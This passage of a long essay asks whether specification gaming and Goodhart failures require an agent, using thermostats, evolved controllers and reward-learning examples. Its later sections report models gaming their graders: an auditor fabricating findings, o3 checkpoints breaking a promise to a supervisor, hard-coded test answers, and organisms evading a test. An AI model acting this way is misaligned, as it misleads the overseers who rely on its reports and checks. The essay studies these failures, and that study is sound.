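and then keep only the options with the highest values of M. In the *weak* form of the law, selecting more strictly eventually stops improving the goal. In the *strong* form, it harms the goal. Which one occurs depends mainly on how common very large discrepancies are. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, even a very good proxy can support only mild selection. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, it may be counterproductive to keep fewer than about the top 14 percent of options. To keep the top 1 percent safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

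*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal, as the heater's does. In one of its examples, large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal, and selecting on the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Optimisation in the model means only that the proxy exceeds a rising threshold, whatever the cause. The model includes no adversary, so the mathematics supports the claim that Goodhart's law does not require one.

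These theorems are about selection from a probability distribution, so they don't apply directly to a loop that settles at a setpoint, but their definitions can still be used. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* defines the weak form as the case where the goal stays below its best value however strongly the proxy is pushed. The heater fits this definition because it has enough power to bring the room to 21 °C, but the room stays at 19.5 °C.

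The Taum Sauk failure looks like the strong form of Goodhart's law. At first, the reservoir became usefully fuller as the reading rose towards the shutdown level. Once the water passed the lowest panel of the wall, each further rise in the reading brought the reservoir closer to collapse, even as the plant approached its setpoint. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the strong form may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the environment in which it operates, "even without machine learning". The pump controller was a very simple algorithm that compared a number with two thresholds.

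*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that with general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the developers can't write their true goal as a formula. A reservoir's operators can write theirs, which is to keep the water below the top of the lowest panel, and they could have checked the gauge against the wall at any time. This makes Goodhart effects easier to find in control loops than in AI systems, even when the control action causes them.

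The harm also depends on how much the controller can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the reward in astronomical detail. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still use the same proxy to improve on the present state. A thermostat doesn't choose among plans as such an agent does, but physical limits protect the household in a comparable way. The heater can't run above full power, so it can't push the reading more than 5 °C above the room. The pumps at Taum Sauk, by contrast, were strong enough to lift water over the wall.

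## Whether a fixed controller can game its specification

A lamp that warms a thermostat doesn't cause a Goodhart effect, but the cold room might still fit premise 2's other label, specification gaming.

### What the definition covers

Read literally, the definition by Krakovna and colleagues covers a thermostat that holds its sensor reading at 21 °C while the room is at some other temperature. The thermostat satisfies its literal specification (the reading) without achieving the intended outcome (a room at 21 °C). The definition doesn't mention an agent or learning, and it requires no intention except the designer's. In the myth of King Midas, one of the post's illustrations, the golden touch also follows a fixed rule, turning everything Midas touches to gold, as he asked, including his food.

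Some controller accidents fall outside even this wide definition. At Crystal River 3, the false signals froze at values away from their setpoints, so the control system met neither its literal objective nor the intended one.

The definition is too broad because it also covers cases that nobody would call gaming. If a cook sets a kitchen timer to six minutes for an egg that needs eight, the timer meets its specification exactly and the egg is runny. If gaming includes such cases, premise 2 is true of thermostats, but the conclusion is only that a device can carry out a bad instruction without being an agent, which nobody disputes.

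Other parts of the post suggest a narrower meaning. Krakovna and colleagues write of agents that find shortcuts and exploit loopholes, and they warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. This warning makes sense if gaming requires *selection on the proxy*, a search in which some process picks, from several possible behaviours, one that scores well on the stated objective but misses its purpose. The warning doesn't apply to the timer, since a better timer would leave the egg just as runny.

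*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, includes a similar requirement in its formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

### A radiator and a lamp

Suppose it is 6 °C outside and a room needs 15 °C of warming to reach its setpoint of 21 °C. The room has a radiator, and a lamp right beside the temperature sensor.

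| Device | Warming of the sensor per kW | Warming of the room per kW | Power that brings the reading to 21 °C | Resulting room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator | 10 °C | 10 °C | 1.5 kW | 21 °C |
| Lamp | 100 °C | 10 °C | 0.15 kW | 7.5 °C |

A fixed controller wired to the radiator settles at 1.5 kW, and the room is warm. The lamp makes no difference because the controller can't switch it on.

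Now replace the controller with a cost minimiser, a device that can use either heat source and has to bring the reading to 21 °C with as little electricity as possible. With p₁ for the radiator's power and p₂ for the lamp's, it solves

minimise p₁ + p₂, subject to 10·p₁ + 100·p₂ = 15,

where neither power can be negative. A degree on the sensor costs 0.1 kW through the radiator and 0.01 kW through the lamp. The minimiser therefore uses the lamp alone, at 0.15 kW, and warms the room by 1.5 °C.

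Both devices warm the room by 10 °C per kilowatt, so minimising total power also minimises the room's warmth. The condition on the reading was supposed to prevent this, and would have if the radiator had been the only heat source.

The minimiser can be very simple. It could run each device for a while, record how far the reading rises per kilowatt, and keep the device with the higher figure. It would store two numbers, 10 and 100, which both describe the sensor. It would have no representation of the room and no intention to cheat.

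The effect can be partial. If the lamp holds only a 50-watt bulb, it can raise the reading by at most 5 °C. The radiator has to supply the other 10 °C, which takes 1 kW, and the room reaches 16.5 °C.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return. With the radiator alone, the reading equals the room temperature, so a better score on one is also a better score on the other. Once the lamp is available, the reading becomes hackable, even though the sensor is just as accurate. Whether people can safely use a reading as an objective therefore depends on both the sensor and what the system can do to change the reading.

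If an electrician wired the fixed controller to the lamp by mistake, the controller would settle at 0.15 kW and the room at 7.5 °C, exactly as with the minimiser. But the minimiser uses the lamp because of its score, so it would leave the lamp off if the radiator were better at raising the reading, whereas the miswired controller would still use the lamp.

### Whether an ordinary controller already selects

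One objection is that any integral controller selects on its reading. It changes the heater's power until the reading matches the setpoint, so in a sense it rejects every other power because of the score. The mathematics seems to support this. Let the score be ½e², half the squared error, with a lower score being better. *Gradient descent*, the standard method of improving a score in small steps, would change the power u at the rate

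du/dt = κ·(dy/du)·e,

where κ is a positive constant that sets the size of the steps. If each kilowatt always raises the reading by the same amount, dy/du is constant, and this is simply integral action with kᵢ = κ·(dy/du).

Unlike the cost minimiser, the controller never estimates dy/du. An engineer assumed its sign when connecting the output to a heater. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the reading falls as the power rises, so the error grows and the integral term adds more power until the cooler reaches its limit. The score gets steadily worse, but the controller keeps the same rule. The cost minimiser would measure a negative dy/du in a trial run and leave the cooler off. A fixed controller responds to the error, but selection on the proxy also requires a mechanism that keeps or drops control rules according to their scores.

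In this narrower sense, premise 2 is false of the ordinary misled thermostat but true of the cost minimiser. The conclusion can still follow if the argument starts from the minimiser, provided that a device that compares two numbers and keeps the larger isn't an agent.

### Misspecification and tampering

Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to *misspecification*, a mismatch between the written objective and the intended one, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. But a misspecified objective need not lead to gaming. If a thermostat reads 3 °C too warm, every heater setting that satisfies the specification leaves the room at 18 °C, so no setting also meets the intended objective. In the room with the radiator and the lamp, it is possible to meet both objectives, but the minimiser selects another option because it gives a lower value of the quantity being minimised.

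Krakovna and colleagues describe *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the physical thing that holds its objective, for example by taking over its own computer and setting its reward to a high value. They list preventing it as one of the challenges of specification gaming. A heating device that turned its own setpoint down to 6 °C would be tampering. The lamp is a borderline case. It leaves the setpoint alone, and the sensor correctly measures the air around it, but the lamp is useful to the minimiser only because it heats the sensor so well. In the earlier example of two radiators, power moved to the one nearer the sensor without any tampering.

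A control action can also disturb a sensor when no selection process has favored that action. The pumps at Taum Sauk probably moved the level sensors, but no process had compared ways of filling the reservoir and chosen this one because it scored well.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case with both tampering and selection. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, generates altered versions of the code and makes more copies of those that score well. In one set of experiments, it scored each version by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to that version and all its peers.

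### What a self-tuning controller adds

A self-tuning controller selects its own settings according to how well they work, but it may still have no way to game its specification. If it tunes only the gains of a loop with integral action, one heater and a constant sensor bias, every stable setting brings the reading to the same value and leaves the room temperature off by the same amount.

The result can change if the tuner also controls the filter that smooths the measurements. In an invented example, the weather would make the temperature of an uncontrolled room swing 3 °C either side of its average each day. The sensor is accurate, and the tuner keeps whichever settings give the steadiest filtered reading. With proportional control, a loop gain of 8 and a filter that averages over a few minutes, the room temperature and the filtered reading both swing about a third of a degree either side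 of their averages.

With the same gain and a filter with a ten-day time constant, the filtered reading swings by only about 0.05 °C. The filter removes nearly all of the daily variation, so the heater barely responds and the room swings by almost the full 3 °C. The tuner still keeps this filter. This is also tampering, because the filter is part of the measurement. A person wrote the range of permitted settings, so an engineer who reviewed it could have ruled this filter out in advance.

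### Evolved controllers

Evolutionary search can produce options that nobody wrote down. A program generates candidates, scores them with a *fitness function*, and copies the better ones with random changes.

Lehman and colleagues recount how Feldt used this method in 1997 to design a controller for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the control software varies the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a smooth stop. The fitness function favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

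Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software was creating forces too large for the simulator to store as numbers, so the values rolled over and the calculated force was sometimes zero. Zero force meant no stress, and therefore a perfect score. The search found this exploit without anyone listing overflow as an option. The evolved software only had to produce a large output at the right moment, which required no information about how computers store numbers.

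Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, within a single lifetime, which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The researchers randomly reassigned which objects were edible in each generation so that evolution couldn't build the answers in. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating after it was punished and refusing after it was rewarded, without telling the objects apart. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

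Evolved behaviour can also differ between a test and normal operation. Ofria studied self-replicating digital organisms and wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. The system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

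Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along whole lines of descent.

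Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 that researchers had submitted, so the collection can't show how often evolutionary search goes wrong. But one genuine case is enough for the argument, and it is hard to see how a network with almost no connections could have foresight. Lehman and colleagues also write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

### Learning from reward

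In *reinforcement learning*, the candidates can all come from a single system, which tries actions and is trained to favour those that earned more reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game, *Coast Runners*. The designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

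Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to distinguish two terms. *Reward hacking* means taking actions that earn high reward but were unintended by the designers. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on that reasoning. The boat is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward.

Similar failures occur with far more capable systems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's language model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings appeared, and then used a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

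Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method was harder to game. They also had to include models with nothing hidden in them to keep false alarms rare, because otherwise an auditor would not be penalized for always reporting a problem.

The boat's habit earns reward in only one game. A system trained on many different tasks could learn to work out what the scorer rewards, which helps with all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes, using a simplified mathematical model, that more diverse training makes this reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough diversity lets it dominate by the end, and the diversity required follows roughly a power law.

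Van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on reinforcement-learning runs of language models. These pressures can make a trait more common whether or not it involves reasoning about reward.

### Models that represent the grader

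Current language-model agents can represent their *grader* (the automated process that scores their output), which the lamp, the evolved brake and the boat can't do. It is difficult to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is relying on such a representation. A model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers want will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

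Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model follows its grader or company leaders by changing what it believed about them. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, the researchers can measure how far each follows the grader rather than the leaders.

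In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without the tool. The models were saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
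|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model also became more likely to follow the grader in tests of harmless coding choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. The results also come from training versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released. Even so, the late version's honesty clearly depended on a belief about what earned reward. A heating device would need something like an estimate of when the household checks the room, so that it could use the radiator then and the lamp at other times.

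However, a system can game its specification without representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, out of a narrow learned habit and without reasoning about reward. Meinke, who also worked on the study, describes the reverse case, in which a model seeks reward without hacking it. The model notices that it could write the expected test answers directly into its code but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it.

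Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write expected answers into code, train on test data and downplay problems to score well. Those actions alone don't show whether a model is following a habit or reasoning about its grader. A model following a habit tends to repeat what training rewarded, but one that reasons about its grader may find ways to score well that never occurred in training, or behave differently when it expects no grader.

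### The engineers' own search

A defender of premise 2 might reply that ordinary thermostats are also products of selection. Engineers build prototypes, watch the readings, adjust the gains and keep the designs that hold the setpoint. An installed thermostat is fixed, but so is the evolved aircraft brake once the search has ended. If the brake counts as gaming its specification, excluding the thermostat seems arbitrary.

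The comparison with the brake is partly right. A fixed controller can carry out a behaviour that an earlier process selected for its score, so we can't rule out gaming by inspecting only the finished device. But the failure counts as gaming only if the earlier process favoured the behaviour that fails. The search kept Feldt's brakes because their enormous forces produced perfect scores. Thermostat designs aren't selected for leaving rooms cold when mounted beside a radiator. On a test bench where the sensor and the surrounding air are at the same temperature, a design that controls the reading well also controls the air well. The failure arises when an installer puts the thermostat somewhere the two temperatures differ.

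A behaviour that scored well in testing can fail in new conditions without any gaming. For example, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose between a "task" action and a "conduct" action. The networks always took the conduct action across the range of stakes used in training. When the stakes for the task rose well beyond that range, the probability of the task action reached 0.69 or 0.83, depending on the training method. Their behaviour outside the range was a by-product of what training had favoured inside it. The misplaced thermostat is more like these networks than like the evolved brake.

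The reply would succeed in other circumstances. Suppose a manufacturer judges its prototypes by how steady their displays are, and one prototype shows the setpoint whenever the reading is within a degree of it. The manufacturer chooses that prototype, and every copy it sells makes the room's temperature look steadier than it is. The copies don't select anything, but they behave this way because the manufacturer selected a prototype whose behaviour scored well in its tests.

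AI developers can make the same mistake when they choose between training methods. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models training recipes as a population under selection and notes that further training can improve a proxy while worsening the result that matters in use.

In the simulation, the Italian flat used less gas with the thermostat in the kitchen than with it in the second bedroom. If a landlord had tried both locations and kept the one where the thermostat reached its setpoint on less gas, the cold bedrooms would result from selection on the proxy. If an electrician had put the thermostat in the kitchen because the wiring was there, the cold bedrooms would result from poor placement. The thermostat, its readings and the room temperatures would be the same in both cases.

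## Whether a thermostat is an agent, and whose goal it fails

The third premise of the argument from thermostats is that the loop is not an agent. A thermostat counts as an agent under some definitions but not others, and a few definitions put it in the same category as a trained AI system.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned that idea into a classification of behaviour.

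Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target qualifies because its remaining error controls its course, whereas a clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. They call machines like the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", and use *teleological* for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

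They don't mention thermostats, but a heating system fits their description. The thermostat alone fits less well, because they also require an object to supply the energy for its own actions. A boiler with its own oil tank does that, but the thermostat only switches the boiler on and off.

The heating system's goal is less clear. Teleological behaviour is behaviour in which signals from the goal guide the object. When the sensor is beside a radiator, the signals come from the air around the sensor, so the system reaches its goal when that air is at 21 °C. This definition makes the system purposeful but gives no reason to call the cold room its failure.

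The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to most of the scheme. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly static object would show "behavior" if other things moved around it. And if "correlated" has its ordinary sense of standing in any mutual relationship, a clockwork car that runs into a wall and stops has reached a definite correlation with the wall. Requiring negative feedback excludes the toy car, but Taylor also raised the harder problem of how to identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In the heating system, only the household's wishes make the room a better candidate for the goal than the air around the sensor. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that there seemed to be "little, if anything" in their paper that Taylor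 had not attacked.

### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful, he says, when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on, and he ascribes no beliefs at all to a stone that never changes or acts. He prefers sets of beliefs that are consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal, and he prefers fewer beliefs to more.

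McCarthy concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that the claim is partly a provocation. But the beliefs describe what thermostats with different mechanisms for measuring temperature have in common. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

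In these terms, the thermostat beside the radiator falsely believes that the room is OK and acts sensibly on that belief. Anyone who accepts this might call the thermostat a very modest agent and reject premise 3. But the cold room still wouldn't be a case of specification gaming, because an agent that acts on an honest mistake isn't gaming anything.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects the idea that thermostats have beliefs. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from facts like "humans have beliefs and thermostats don't", and a theory that implies otherwise is false. He holds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a "hunk of metal on the wall" can't have beliefs like these. In his view, people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes. Searle admits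 that he asserts this without argument, but he does give a reason to resist McCarthy's view: if most machines have beliefs, having beliefs no longer distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that attributing beliefs to a thermostat does not require attributing them to all machinery. He reserved belief for systems that are best described as having it, which excludes telephones and light switches. Telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" teaches the child how to turn off the furnace.

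McCarthy and Searle use different tests for whether a thermostat has beliefs. McCarthy requires the ascription to convey information, while Searle requires it to be literally true regardless of who is describing the machine. People who say that gaming needs an agent usually mean more than that it would be convenient to talk about beliefs, so McCarthy's thermostat is weak evidence against premise 3.

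### Calculating which description fits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also starts from how observers explain a system. An observer takes the *intentional stance* when they predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the *physical stance* when they predict it from the system's construction and the laws of physics. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

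*Agents and Devices* turns the choice between the two stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a table that gives an output for each input, and an agent by the goal that it optimises. It gives the two kinds of description equal odds in advance and then applies Bayes's rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g/(M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals on the observer's list. M_d is the same average for the tables.

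A toy thermostat shows why Orseau and colleagues treat a real one as a borderline case. The toy senses only "too cold" or "too warm" and can only switch the heating on or off, so there are four possible tables matching readings to actions. The observer considers three goals: staying near the setpoint, getting as hot as possible and getting as cold as possible. Once the room has been both too cold and too warm, only one table and one goal still fit. M_d is then 1/4 and M_g is 1/3, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 4/7, or 57 percent.

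Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on which goals the observer lists. If the observer adds two more, such as burning as little gas as possible and getting as far from the setpoint as possible, M_g falls to 1/5 and the probability falls to 44 percent. Watching for longer changes neither figure, because the remaining table and the remaining goal both predict everything the thermostat does.

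By this test, a purely reactive trained network can be a much better candidate for agency than a thermostat. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks a move directly from the board position, and it plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device means listing a mass of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

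### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing it in terms of a goal can't be much shorter than listing them. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. For example, a rock can be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

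By one definition, something is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that selects an action for each observation, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

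0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, with the two probabilities for the ice swapped. Choosing left then gives the 0.70. A mouse that has learned about the ice will switch to the left, although the cheese hasn't moved.

To formalize this test, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable in a causal model with a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. In the example, the mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. An experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the placing of the cheese, holds the other fixed and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for instance through repeated trials.

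The same experiments can show what a decision is for. If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. In the model, the cheese is a *utility*, something the agent values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and utilities correctly under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

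We can test a thermostat by replacing the heater with a unit that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the unit on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Its rule doesn't adapt, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

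### A frozen policy gets the same verdict

Developers often *freeze* the policy that reinforcement learning produces, so that it no longer changes after training. In *Coast Runners*, a boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. If someone reversed its steering after training, a frozen policy would keep giving the old commands and the boat would turn the wrong way. Retraining with the steering reversed would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy generally is not.

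So this definition doesn't separate the boat from the thermostat. Neither meets it alone, but both do when considered together with the process that created them. Anyone who counts training as part of the boat must also count design as part of the thermostat, so we can't use the definition to argue that the boat games its specification because it is an agent while the thermostat doesn't because it isn't.

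Under the definition, the processes that created the boat's policy and the thermostat differ in what they adapt to. If a new block gave reward without helping the boat finish the race, training would adapt the policy to hit it. If a lamp began to raise the thermostat's reading without warming the room, designers who knew about it would move the sensor. In the terms of the mouse experiment, the utility is the score for training and the room's actual temperature for the designers. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that gaming requires selection on the proxy.

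The words "in general" allow exceptions. A language model with frozen weights can read in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stop using that command. It has then adapted, without retraining, to a change in what its actions do, so it can pass the test by itself.

The cost minimiser that heated a thermostat's sensor with a lamp can also be an agent by this definition, although it stores only two numbers. It qualifies if it repeats its trial runs every day, because it will then stop using a heater that someone has swapped for a cooler.

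This creates a problem for the argument from thermostats. The minimiser is a better example of specification gaming than the thermostat, but it supports the conclusion only if it isn't an agent. Most processes that select on a proxy will count as agents under the test, because selecting by score is a way of adapting to how actions affect the score. Gaming would then need an agent, though sometimes a very simple one. The heater that warms its own sensor avoids this problem. Its controller is fixed and so fails the test, but the gap between the sensor reading and the room temperature still grows with the control action.

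Under stricter definitions, the minimiser has a weaker claim to agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat is not a true agent because it "merely reacts" and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives with intentionality. The minimiser does compare alternatives, but few people would say it has intentions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that a thermostat's schedule determines in advance whether and when it acts, and classifies the thermostat as a "delegated system". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) puts the thermostat in the simplest category, well below goal-based agents such as a robot taxi that uses a model of the city to compare routes.

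*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that there may be no single answer to whether a thermostat is an agent. It uses four conditions from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places and describe its goal in several ways, and the answer changes with these choices. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar dependence, since whether their method labels a variable a decision or a utility depends on the other variables in the model.

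### Malfunction, design error and misalignment

The cold room is a failure only by the standards of the people who designed or use the system, since the radiator, the sensor and the air all behave as physical laws require. *The Things We Do* describes a cruise control's behaviour as purposeful, but the driver chooses the speed.

These people may have different standards. A manufacturer may require only that the thermostat hold its own reading within half a degree of the setpoint, and the thermostat beside the radiator does this. A landlord who pays for the gas might not mind the cold bedrooms in the Italian flat. We therefore have to settle whose standard applies before classifying a failure.

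In a *malfunction*, such as the stuck valve in McCarthy's house, a part doesn't do what its designer specified. McCarthy also considers a thermostat with cut wires to the furnace, and distinguishes the concept of a broken temperature control system from that of a collection of parts. A collection of parts can't be broken unless it is supposed to do something.

In a *design error*, every part works as specified, but the specification or the arrangement doesn't serve its purpose. The thermostat beside the radiator is an example, if we count its installation as part of the design. Replacing it with a new one of the same model would not warm the room. A malfunction and a design error can occur in the same accident. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, the miscalibrated vane was a malfunction, and letting a single vane trigger MCAS was a design error.

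In *misalignment*, a system pursues an objective that differs from the one people intended. Kenton and colleagues discuss a suggested example in which a content recommender nudges users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. But if the developers built that model from past users' clicks, training could still adapt the recommendations to how content changes people's opinions. The system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though its designers chose the new objective to prevent that.

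Removing one source of sensor error can help distinguish design error from misalignment. If a household removes a lamp from beside an ordinary thermostat, the reading becomes accurate and the room warms up. If it removes the lamp from the cost minimiser's room but leaves a hairdryer near the sensor that the minimiser can switch on, the minimiser will probably use the hairdryer. The household has to change the objective, because the minimiser adapts to the loss of any one shortcut. By this test, the ordinary thermostat's cold room is a design error. People can use "misalignment" more loosely for any mismatch between a specification and an intention, but that definition would also cover a kitchen timer set for too short a time.

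### The people behind the failure

If the standard of failure always comes from people, an opponent can object that the thermostat argument still depends on agency. People wanted a warm room, chose 21 °C and hung the thermostat beside the radiator. Without them, the air temperature would still vary, but nothing would have failed. Searle's view of tools seems to support the objection, since he attributes all their purposes to the people who make and use them.

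The reply is that an agent may be needed to define a failure but not to produce it. A plant counts as a weed only because a gardener doesn't want it there, but the gardener's dislike doesn't make it grow. Similarly, suppose the equipment and setpoint of a control loop stay fixed and only what people want changes. If the household moves out and leaves the heating on, the sensor still settles at 21 °C and the far end of the room at 17 °C. If the next occupants like 17 °C, the same temperatures count as a success. No one even has to choose the setpoint, because a falling book could knock the dial to 21 °C and produce the same temperatures.

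The tenant with the cold pack fails this test because the bias depends on what the tenant wants. A tenant who no longer wanted extra heat would remove the pack from the thermostat, and the bias would disappear. The rat breeding in Hanoi likewise depended on people wanting the bounty. At Taum Sauk, whatever the staff had decided beforehand, the water disturbed the pipe without anyone wanting the sensors to move.

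An opponent could still object that people built all this equipment. Kenton and colleagues lend this objection some support, since they count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. But by the time the room is cold, the designers are no longer adapting anything, and the room stays cold partly because nobody who knows about the radiator is changing the installation. And if a human maker is enough for agency, the collapse of a bridge needs an agent too, so needing one is not particular to Goodhart's law.

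The reply does require narrowing the argument's conclusion that Goodhart-style failure needs no agency at all. The heater that warms its own sensor supports only the claim that the mechanism producing the failure need not contain an agent. The result must still be bad by some standard, and it is harder to settle whether that standard has to come from an agent. John and colleagues find proxy failure in peacocks' plumage, which nobody designed, so their account depends on evolution being able to supply such a standard.

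## Whether a controller represents its goal, and what it needs to notice a bad sensor

The fourth premise of the argument from thermostats is that the loop does not represent its goal. The control rules contain no term for the room's temperature, but their setpoint and reading are internal states that appear to stand for temperatures. A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for the outcome a system is meant to bring about. If the setpoint and reading stand for the room's temperature, the thermostat has a goal representation and the premise is false.

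### The dial and the strip

In an older thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as its temperature changes and switches the furnace on and off, as UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* describes. When the house cools far enough below the set point, the strip touches a contact or tilts a mercury switch, which completes the circuit and starts the heating. When the house has warmed, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which the strip switches the furnace.

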